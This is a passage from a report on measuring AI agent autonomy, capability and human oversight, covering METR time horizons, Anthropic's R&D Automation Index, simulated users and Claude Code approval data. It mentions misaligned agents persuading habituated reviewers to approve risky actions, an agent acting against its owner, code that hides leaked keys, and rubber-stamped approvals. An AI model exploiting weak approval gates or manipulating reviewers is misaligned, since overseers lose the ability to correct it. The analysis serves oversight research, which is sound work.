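The formula has two further weaknesses. It rates an agent at the highest level it passes, even if it fails a lower one. An agent that scores 0.60 at level 5 and 0.85 at level 6 would be rated 6 when H is 0.80. The formula also omits the "statistical confidence" that Wang and colleagues' definition requires, so an agent that attempts one task at level 14 and succeeds would be rated 14. An evaluator could fix both problems by requiring a pass at every lower level and a minimum number of tasks at each level.

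These weaknesses matter because there is little data on the most complex tasks. Outside computing, business and office work, Wang and colleagues found few tasks with a complexity above 6. In software engineering, where agents do best and benchmarks are plentiful, success still fell sharply as complexity rose. Agents had more autonomy in design tasks. They did best at self-contained work, such as reasoning and producing an output. They were worse at finding information and coordinating with others, particularly in simpler tasks, so success does not always fall steadily with complexity.

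Comparisons between models are even more limited, because different benchmarks tested different agents. On the few coding benchmarks that allowed a fair comparison, Claude models did better than GPT models. Agents built with OpenHands, a framework that lets a model edit and run code, did better than those built with SWE-agent, a rival framework. Both advantages were clearest at medium complexity, and Wang and colleagues warn that they may not hold at other levels.

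The benchmarks also leave out much of the economy. Wang and colleagues mapped 43 of them to US occupations and found that they focus mostly on computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of workers. Only 1.4% of the examples involved management and 0.3% involved legal work. Even if the formula works well, a law firm would struggle to find an autonomy level for contract review.

With enough data, the measure is useful for deciding how to divide work. In one example, a user wants an agent to implement a reinforcement-learning algorithm with at least 80% reliability. The agent's record on tasks of that complexity is too weak, so Wang and colleagues' system recommends splitting the job into simpler parts, such as writing one loop of the program, and giving those to the agent.

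The project's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, goes further and presents the measure as a way to find the right autonomy level for each agent and to know when human oversight is necessary. The formula can't do that alone, because it has no term for harm. The company would want someone to check payments even if the agent handled them as reliably as reminders. It could set a higher H for payments, but the autonomy level would then depend on risk, which the company must estimate separately.

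### METR's time horizon

METR, the non-profit evaluation group, uses human working time where Wang and colleagues use steps. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

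METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. METR also reads off an 80% horizon, the length at which it expects the model to succeed four times out of five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online guide, recommends the 80% figure for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

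The two figures can be far apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, METR's 50% horizon is about 12 hours and its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which makes b about 0.6. On the same curve, a company that wanted 98% reliability could hand over only tasks that take a person about one minute. METR doesn't publish a 98% figure, and an estimate so far along the curve is unreliable. Even so, a 50% horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that anyone can leave the model alone for a day's work.

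Claude Opus 4.6 is still within the range that METR's tasks can measure, but Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, is at the edge of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Mythos Preview could handle "at least" 16 hours of work. METR treats figures above 16 hours as less reliable, as the website Globaia also notes, because it has too few long tasks. If a model passes nearly every task in the set, METR has too few failures to tell where the model's limit lies and can't easily distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 60.

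METR revised its tasks in January 2026. It removed some flawed tasks and, according to Metavert, increased the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post, describes the much higher estimate of the rate of AI progress as the most important result. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. An unaided test is easy to repeat, but its results are comparable over time only if the tasks stay the same.

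Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, where success is easy to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that the tasks leave out some of what real researchers may have to do, such as coordinating five projects at once, dealing with a million lines of code and working without a clear test of success. Anthropic explains, in a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, that the tasks also don't involve other people or real consequences. A time horizon therefore estimates what a model can do alone on well-defined technical work, not how long people actually leave agents to work.

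### Capability as a ceiling

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept that skill limits autonomy but treat the two as distinct. They rate AI systems by performance and generality, and separately list autonomy levels that describe the system's role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and, at Level 5, fully autonomous agent. These labels are easy to confuse with those of Feng and colleagues, which describe the *user's* role. A "consultant" in *Levels of AGI* is the AI system, which helps when a person calls on it.

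Morris and colleagues say that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not require anyone to use them. They expect people to keep driving for pleasure, to learn or to take a driving test even when cars can drive themselves everywhere. They would also rate a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, since laws and public attitudes can delay deployment for reasons unrelated to capability.

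If c is the highest level that an agent's capability unlocks and a is the level its owner chooses, this position amounts to

a ≤ c

For the payment agent, c might be 5 while a is 4. The gap results from the company's decision, and a better model would widen it by raising c without changing a.

The inequality is advice, however, and owners can ignore it. A developer can release an unreliable agent with no supervision, making a greater than c. A company that recorded only c would miss this case, the one it most needs to know about.

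*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) separates the quantities further, profiling each agent on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control, so it describes the agent and not its owner's policy, as in Lassiter and Bent's definition. Efficacy is how far an agent can perceive and affect its environment, which is closer to what this report calls agency than to a success rate. Goal complexity is how difficult a set of aims the agent can pursue, and generality is the range of tasks and settings in which it can work.

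A profile like this separates agents that could get the same score on a single scale. A program that plays only Go chooses every move itself but has little generality and no effect outside the game. A driverless taxi is also narrow, but it can injure someone. Neither profile includes the agent's success rate or how closely its operator is watching, so a company would still have to record both.

### An index of work that Claude "leads"

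In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's own AI research and development its Claude models carry out. The index measures autonomy in real work rather than in a test. It uses a scale that Epoch AI published in June alongside a list of more than sixty AI research tasks.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
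| AL0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up | Works much as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Does most of the work and reviews everything |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | Does large parts of the task | Directs closely, makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| AL4 ("leads") | Does most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves the output |
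| AL5 | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, the top level. That level would require Claude to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with no human involvement.

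An agent can "lead" work under close supervision, because the word describes who does most of the work. On this scale the finance department's payment agent is at AL4, even though every payment goes through an approval gate. "Claude leads 26%" therefore doesn't mean that nobody checks 26% of the work.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, explains how Anthropic made the ratings. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

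Anthropic therefore used its own models to judge how much its models had done. The second model may correct some of the first one's errors, but both could tend to give AI too much credit or to miss human work that leaves no written trace, such as a conversation in a corridor. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the company also plans to have outside evaluators verify its safety practices and monitor key metrics.

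METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of an Anthropic risk report from February and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents, questions that were too coarse, and a format that made well-calibrated answers difficult. With 15,000 tasks and 378 fine categories, the new index should do better on the first two points, but someone outside the company still needs to rate a sample of the same tasks.

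The percentage also depends on how the company divides its work into tasks. Suppose Claude leads two of ten equally weighted tasks, or 20%. If an analyst splits one of those into four smaller tasks, Claude now leads five of thirteen, or 38%, though the work is the same. Weighting tasks by the time they take would avoid this if the company could measure that time consistently.

The bigger problem with using one scale is that an AL4 rating has two possible explanations. A person may approve Claude's output because Claude still makes too many mistakes, or because company policy requires approval of work that Claude could finish alone. IT之家 adds that the index's figures would probably change if AI companies agreed to slow development together, as Anthropic's chief executive has proposed. Such an agreement could lower the index without making Claude less capable.

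So the index measures neither capability nor oversight alone. It is a good record of how one company works. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to come from small rating errors, although a consistent bias in the ratings could have exaggerated it. Anthropic reports figures on the monitoring of its agents separately, which suggests that it doesn't think automation levels describe supervision well enough either.

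### Agents that need only one approval

Feng and colleagues object more directly to unaided tests. When they wrote *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both had safety policies that set some of their danger thresholds by what a model could do autonomously, such as carrying out AI research. They consider two agents that try to make money. One succeeds alone, while the other succeeds only once a user gives a simple approval. In a test with no user, the second agent looks safer, but in practice the two pose similar risks.

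Suppose agent X completes a dangerous task in 80% of attempts, with or without help. Agent Y completes it in 10% of attempts alone and in 78% after one approval. If the threshold is 50% unaided success, only X crosses it. But anyone who wants the task done can click "yes", which makes Y almost as dangerous as X.

Agent Y's low score may reflect its instructions rather than a lack of skill. If its developer has told it to ask before every consequential action, it will stop and wait, and an unaided test will record a failure because nobody answers. Without that instruction, its score could immediately rise from 10% to 78%. The unaided score would therefore partly measure the developer's settings, which proponents of a single scale wanted to avoid.

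Unaided success still matters, because a willing person is not always there. Let w be the chance that someone is present and gives the approval, s₀ the success rate without it and s₁ the success rate with it. The overall success rate is

w × s₁ + (1 − w) × s₀

| Chance of approval (w) | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 44% |
| 0 | 80% | 10% |

A criminal using the agent will approve whatever it proposes, so w is close to 1 and Feng and colleagues are right that the two agents pose nearly the same risk. If the agent is acting against its owner's wishes and the owner would refuse, w is close to 0 and agent X is far more dangerous. Scale also matters, because a thousand copies of agent X can work through the night without the thousand approvals that copies of agent Y would need.

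A person can approve a harmful action without wanting the harm. Feng and colleagues worry about users who stop paying attention and approve by habit, and about misaligned agents (agents whose goals conflict with their users') that gradually persuade such users to approve risky actions. Either would raise w for an agent whose owner believes it is under control. If a tired reviewer approves nine requests in ten, agent Y's success rate is 71%, well above the threshold it had seemed to be safely below.

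A laboratory can test for both situations by running each dangerous task twice, once with the agent alone and once with a simulated user who grants a single approval. Kolluri and colleagues' completion rates at k = 0 and k = 1 already have this form. For agent Y they would be 10% and 78%. A safety policy based only on the first figure would omit every case where a user grants approval.

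## Does a capability score hold when a human helps?

Benchmarks usually test agents alone, but many companies deploy them alongside people. Such a company can rely on a benchmark's ranking only if human help raises every agent's score by about the same amount. Here are invented scores for two agents that attempt the same 100 tasks, first alone and then with a person who answers their questions.

| | Alone | With help | Gain |
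|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 60 | 85 | 25 |
| Agent Y | 70 | 75 | 5 |

Working alone, Y scores 10 points higher than X, but help adds 20 points more to X's score than to Y's, so X is the better agent with help. If help had added 10 points to both, Y would have stayed ahead, and the company could have bought Y based on the unaided scores.

Help may also be available on only some tasks. If someone can answer on a random half of the tasks, both agents score 72.5. Y is therefore the better choice for a company whose staff can help with fewer than half of the tasks, and X is better if they can help with more.

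X might gain more because it asks better questions, or because it lacks facts the person happens to know. The first explanation is plausible, because Trinh and colleagues found that models of similar ability differed widely in how many gaps they resolved by asking.

### The same agent with and without help

The clearest experiment with real helpers is the Minecraft study in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, where the agent asks for help after a set number of failures. Ten people who knew the game served as experts, and each worked through all 15 tasks with the agent. The researchers compared the unaided agent with three versions that could consult the expert. In the simplest, the expert read the agent's log and gave advice. In the other two, a separate language model questioned the expert and turned the answers into a plan.

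| Version | Success on medium tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average human time on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 64% | 10% | None |
| Expert reads the log | 86% | 68% | 310 seconds |
| Smaller questioning model | 94% | 78% | 122 seconds |
| Larger questioning model | 96% | 82% | 79 seconds |

All four versions completed every easy task, so help made no difference there. On hard tasks, the larger questioning model beat the log by 14 points and took about a quarter of the expert's time. The researchers had trained it on general question-answering and not on Minecraft, so its advantage came from making better use of the expert. The three helped versions are the same agent until somebody answers, so a test without help could not detect this advantage.

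A score achieved with human help also depends on how many times the agent may fail before it asks for help. On the stone-pickaxe task, raising this limit from one failure to three cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to about 10%. Limits above three reduced the success rate and saved little more of the expert's time, which levelled off at 50–60 seconds. A developer who reports only the success rate could therefore improve it by lowering the limit and using more of the expert's time.

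The score also depends on what the helper knows. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web agent that plans with its user and can ask for help when it gets stuck. The paper tests it on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The agent ran on GPT-4o and completed 30.3% of the tasks alone. It completed 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, and 51.9% with one that ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for each task. Knowing the task seems to have helped more than greater general ability, although 162 tasks are too few to be sure about a 9-point difference.

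The agent asked the better-informed user for help in only 10% of tasks, but the user also commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer whenever the agent failed to give one, which happened in 18% of tasks. If all those answers were right and the agent would have failed those tasks alone, they would account for 18 of the 21.6 points gained. The true figure is probably lower, but some successes credited to the agent came from the user's answers. The user also gave away the answer in 6% of the tasks where the agent did reply.

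### When a second person makes the task harder

Involving someone else can also lower a score. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, built a phone-support test in which the agent controls the company's records and a simulated customer controls the phone. To restore a data connection, the agent may have to switch on roaming in the records and then persuade the customer to turn off airplane mode. They ran 114 of these tasks four times each, in three modes:

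- In shared control, the agent and the customer each use their own tools.
- In the no-user mode, the agent gets a written summary of the problem and controls both sets of tools.
- In the third mode, the agent gets the correct sequence of steps but still has to guide the customer through some of them.

With shared control, two models from April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, completed 34% and 42% of the tasks. Barres and colleagues report drops of 18% and 25% from the no-user mode. Their results by task length suggest that these are percentage points, which would put the no-user scores at about 52% and 67%. On that reading, o4-mini leads in both modes, but its lead shrinks from 15 points to 8 with shared control, so the no-user scores are a poor guide to the size of the gap. Being given the correct sequence of steps also helped o4-mini more than GPT-4.1.

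Besides removing the customer, the no-user mode gives the agent extra tools, and so more agency, and includes the criteria for success in the written summary. When there is a customer, the agent must guide them, and they don't supervise the agent or catch its mistakes. The drop therefore measures the difficulty of working through another person. It doesn't show a finance department that approval gates make an agent worse at paying invoices.

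The score also depended on the customer. Agents tended to do better with a patient office administrator who knew the basic phone settings than with a retired librarian who had little technical knowledge. A company that tested its agent only on confident customers would probably overestimate how well the agent would do with less confident ones.

### A reversal in real scores

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the example of agents X and Y, because it tested four models both alone and with a simulated user. The user, played by GPT-4o, had facts and preferences that the agent could not see. The agents planned trips, analysed tables of data and wrote the "related work" sections of research papers, which review earlier studies. In one version with the user, an extra planning step made the agent choose between acting, sending a message and waiting. All four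 models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but few experiments compare the same models with and without a user.

On the related-work task, Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when each worked alone, 0.727 to 0.617 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the user and the planning step, Claude scored higher, 0.736 to 0.679. Adding both raised Claude's score by 0.119 and lowered Llama's by 0.048.

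However, these scores cover only work that the agents finished within the step limit. With the user involved, Claude finished 90% of its related-work sections and Llama finished 99%. Counting unfinished work as zero, by multiplying quality by the share of work finished, changes the result.

| Task and model | Quality alone | Quality with user | Quality × share finished, alone | Quality × share finished, with user |
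|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related work: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.617 | 0.736 | 0.598 | 0.662 |
| Related work: Llama 3.1 70B | 0.727 | 0.679 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Travel plans: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.577 | 0.682 | 0.571 | 0.642 |
| Travel plans: GPT-4 Turbo | 0.615 | 0.703 | 0.603 | 0.600 |

On related work, the reversal disappears, though Llama's lead shrinks from 0.100 to 0.010. On travel plans, a reversal appears. GPT-4 Turbo leads on quality with or without the user, but when unfinished plans count as zero, it leads only without the user, and Claude leads with the user. Help can therefore change which of two real models scores higher, but whether it does so here depends on the marking rule.

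The planning step complicates the comparison because it changes the software as well as the human's involvement. Without the planning step, Llama kept its lead on related work when the user took part, by 0.675 to 0.621. Shao and colleagues tested whether each model's gain was statistically significant, but not whether the differences between models were, so a gap as small as 0.010 is little evidence that one model is better.

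They then recruited 99 people to work with the GPT-4o version, in 150 sessions. Real users preferred the joint result to the unaided agent's in 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections. The unaided agent had only the original request, without the preferences that users mentioned later. These results are good evidence that help is useful, but they provide no evidence about rankings, because people worked with only one model. None of these four experiments compares how several models perform when real people help.

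### When and why people step in

Researchers decide what help an agent gets in a test, but users decide in ordinary use. Huq and colleagues found that web users stepped in to correct mistakes, state preferences or get past awkward pages. These kinds of help may affect rankings differently. A user might realize they want a particular toothpaste brand only when the agent picks another. No agent can guess that preference beforehand, so stating it could help all agents about equally, if they act on it. Corrections should help an agent more when it makes many mistakes that users can easily spot than when its mistakes look right, even with the same reviewer.

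People also differ in how they help. Huq and colleagues sorted their participants into four groups:

- *Hands-off* users let the agent finish by itself.
- *Takeover* users step in rarely and late, then tend to complete the task themselves.
- *Hands-on* users step in often and share the work with the agent.
- *Collaborative* users make short, early corrections and hand control back.

The groups are tentative because there were only 20 participants. But a score "with a human" could describe anything from an agent working uninterrupted to a person finishing the job. If a company's employees are mostly hands-off, agent X will score closer to 60 than 85, however much help is officially available.

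An agent could get more from its users if it could predict when they wanted to step in, but models do this badly. Huq and colleagues tested models on 251 recorded steps and scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does. For predicting the steps where people intervened, GPT-4o scored 0.198 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.286. A smaller model, Gemma 27B, scored 0.302 after training on the recordings. Its overall accuracy was 85.3%, the same as always predicting that nobody would step in.

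Even so, the live web agent got higher ratings with such a predictor added. Sixteen people used a version that paused when the predictor predicted they would step in, and their ratings averaged 36.8% above those for the earlier version. Both versions used the same agent to carry out the tasks. The comparison is weak, however, because 12 of the 16 had never used the earlier version, and ratings don't measure whether the agent completed more tasks.

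OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how the company's researchers use coding agents, has the best recent figure for long professional work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The figure is approximate because an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases.

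If agents had succeeded at 70% of these tasks (an invented figure), fewer than 35% of all the tasks would have succeeded without anyone stepping in. The agents' unaided success rate could be higher, because some interventions may have been unnecessary. But the 70% would still describe agents and researchers working together, so it isn't directly comparable with METR's results, which come from unaided tests.

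### Whether simulated users can stand in for people

Hiring people for every test is slow and expensive, so most of these experiments used a language model as the user. The model has to perform its role correctly, which *UserProxyBench* (2026) calls "functional fidelity" and distinguishes from how human the user seems. A simulated user may sound natural and still leak information, invent facts or end the conversation too early. The agent is then no longer doing the intended task, even if its score stays the same.

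Barres and colleagues had two people check each conversation in a sample for such errors. The simulated customer made an error in 16% of conversations in the phone-support test, compared with 40% in a retail test and 47% in an airline test. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do. According to the paper's text and results table, 6% of the phone conversations had an error serious enough to prevent success, but according to the table's caption, none did.

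A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and with the same agent. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when the conversation went wrong. They also tended to rate the agent more favourably than people did. An agent that is bad at asking for missing details would not be penalised for it in such a test, but would do worse with customers who leave them out.

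In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model behind the simulated user moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. They also ran the retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

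A 9-point shift would nearly cancel agent Y's unaided lead over X if it affected only one of them, but the ranking would hold if it affected both equally. The ranking may therefore depend on the choice of simulator, which an evaluator can test with little effort by ranking the same agents with several simulated users.

Agents make similar kinds of mistakes with simulated users and with real people, but their completion rates can differ. Shao and colleagues labelled the failures in 150 sessions with people and 150 with a simulated user, and the types of error ranked similarly in the two sets, with a correlation of 0.80. But in travel planning, the GPT-4o agent finished 74% of its plans with the simulated user and all of them with real people, who made sure the work got done.

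Simulated users are therefore good for finding faults and for making repeatable first comparisons, but a company should confirm close results with human users. The finance department could use a simulated user to check that its payment agent waits for approval, but not to test its reviewers.

### Autonomy as joint work

If an agent's results depend this much on who is helping, it may be a mistake to score the agent separately. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* that autonomy arises from interactions between "the machine, the work to be accomplished, and the situation", and is not a part that engineers can add to a machine. A home thermostat, for example, works without help indoors but would fail outside in Antarctica. A US Navy SEAL may look highly autonomous but depends on a team and on the wider mission.

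Like Parasuraman and colleagues, they hold that automation changes people's work as well as replacing it, and that a single level cannot describe a job with many functions. They add that the division of labour may change from one minute to the next, and that it is not always clear which of two actions is more autonomous. They cite a report in which the US Defense Science Board urged the Department of Defense to stop debating definitions of the levels.

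Bradshaw and colleagues still recommend describing a system by at least two dimensions: self-sufficiency, or how well it can manage without help, and self-directedness, or how free it is from outside control. These are close to a capability score and an autonomy level. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more than their operating rules allowed, because engineers feared an expensive failure and managed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they call the opposite case, a machine with more freedom than its abilities justify, over-trust. Identifying either problem requires estimating the two dimensions separately.

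Their objection is stronger against a capability score that is presented as measuring the agent alone. Even an unaided score depends on the people who chose the tasks, supplied the tools and wrote the instructions. In the no-user mode of the phone-support test, the agent relied on a clear written summary that few real customers could provide.

The separate scales remain usable if each capability score is reported with the human help the agent received. For agent X, the record might read: "60 alone; 85 with two minutes per task from an experienced employee who answers questions but cannot edit." The record should include what the helper knows and may do, when the agent asks for help, and how much of the helper's time it uses. Testini and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluations consider both the quality of the result and the amount of human labour. A company can then see that X is the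 better buy only if it has an experienced employee to spare.

No evaluator can test every agent with every kind of helper, so a practical minimum is two scores, one for the agent alone and one for the agent with the human help the company plans to use. The second score doesn't separate the agent's contribution from the helper's. If the helper supplies the final answer, as the simulated user sometimes did for Magentic-UI, the score reflects their joint performance, and the evaluator should report how often that happened.

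## Does the stated oversight take place?

The oversight that a policy or software setting prescribes (nominal oversight) can differ from the supervision that takes place (effective oversight). In the finance department, policy requires an employee to approve every payment. If the employee clicks "approve" after two seconds without opening the invoice, the payment agent is working almost unsupervised, although its settings page shows a required approval for every payment. The reminder agent sends its e-mails without approval, but a cautious manager might watch its log all morning and stop it whenever a recipient looks wrong. An assessor who read only the two settings pages would rate the payment agent's autonomy too low and the reminder agent's too high.

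The gate rate has the same weakness, since it counts gates without measuring what people do at them. To score effective oversight, an assessor needs evidence of how people behave.

### What developers disclose

A company choosing an agent usually has to start with what the developer says about it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had disclosed about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, then invited the developers to correct the entries. Only four developers sent substantive comments. The index described autonomy using Feng and colleagues' five user roles.

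| Type of agent | Number in the Index | Typical autonomy level |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1–3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1–2 while someone designs them, often 3–5 once deployed |

The last row shows why giving each product a single level can be misleading. A person who builds a workflow agent chooses its triggers and actions by hand, but the finished agent may start work whenever an e-mail arrives, with nobody present. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. A chat product can also range from answering questions at Level 1 to doing long research tasks at Level 3 or above.

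Three command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments. Five agents have a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that act autonomously have no documented stop control.

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. They didn't test the agents, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a control is missing. Nine agents had published capability benchmarks, but only five had published any internal safety results. The fields on autonomy and control describe the product's autonomy levels, approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops. They don't show whether users read what they approve, which would require data on usage.

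### Approvals and interruptions in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on usage data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code. The API covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could analyse only single tool calls there and could not link them into sessions.

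In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, looking only at users' settings would overstate the decline in supervision.

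The data fit that explanation but don't establish it. The post gives the two rates separately, so the users who approve automatically may not be the ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise may reflect users discovering the automatic setting.

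An interruption rate of 9% overstates how often people catch a mistake, because some interruptions are not supervision. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Someone may still test the finished compiler, but Anthropic can't see a review that happens later in a customer's own system.

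Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. In a validation exercise, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the percentages as upper limits on human involvement. Any unseen later reviews would raise the true figures, so the net error is unclear.

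Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that people remain closely involved in many deployments. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems in 26 domains. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which summarises their results, 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. These figures don't measure how good the interventions and evaluations were.

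### When the agent stops itself

In Claude Code, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened on harder tasks. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
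| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

These stops can add effective oversight that no company setting requires. For example, Claude may still ask a user who has turned off every approval prompt to choose between two designs. A count of stops doesn't show whether they came at the right moments, so an assessor would also need the agent's escalation precision and recall. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask needlessly or at the wrong time, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it stops.

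### Risk and autonomy across a million tool calls

Claude scored 998,481 tool calls from the API separately on risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant an error would have no consequences, and a 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and plotted each group's average scores.

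| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Sending meeting reminders automatically | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Hiding code that leaks access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Risk and autonomy vary separately, so a company that recorded only one of the two scores could not infer the other. The reminders and the hidden code have similar autonomy scores, but their risk scores are more than four points apart. The medical-records group has more risk and much less autonomy than the reminders, as it should under the risk view.

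The plot is weaker evidence that people deliberately supervise risky work more closely. Few groups combine high risk with high autonomy, but few groups are high-risk to begin with. If 5% of groups were high-risk, 30% were highly autonomous, and the two were unrelated, only 1.5% would be both. That corner of the plot would look almost empty even though nobody had adjusted autonomy to risk.

The plot also does not test whether capability and oversight vary separately, because it has no score for how well the agents performed. Its autonomy score does not measure human oversight either, since an agent can follow detailed instructions with nobody watching. The same model made both ratings from the same limited context, which did not show whether a trade involved real money. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions, including the hidden code, were security tests.

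A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. The second figure counts restricted permissions as a safeguard, although they limit what an agent can do and don't require anyone to supervise it. About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often test the result before it does any harm, so these percentages may not apply to payments.

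### Approving without reading

In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's default for several subscription plans from manual approval to "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), includes figures on how people had used the manual approval prompts.

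Users approved 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would do the same if the other 3% were bad. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to object when asked about the direction of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found a similar division. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Much of the effective oversight in Claude Code may therefore happen when people discuss the plan, while the settings page counts prompts about individual commands.

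Many users had also weakened the approval gates. By June 2026, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Some users kept manual approval but added a rule allowing any Python program to run, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. An assessor who looked only at the approval mode would miss that rule.

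To test whether approvals catch errors, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the vendor recorded what each tester did. The classifier then judged the same commands. From the published totals, the results break down as follows:

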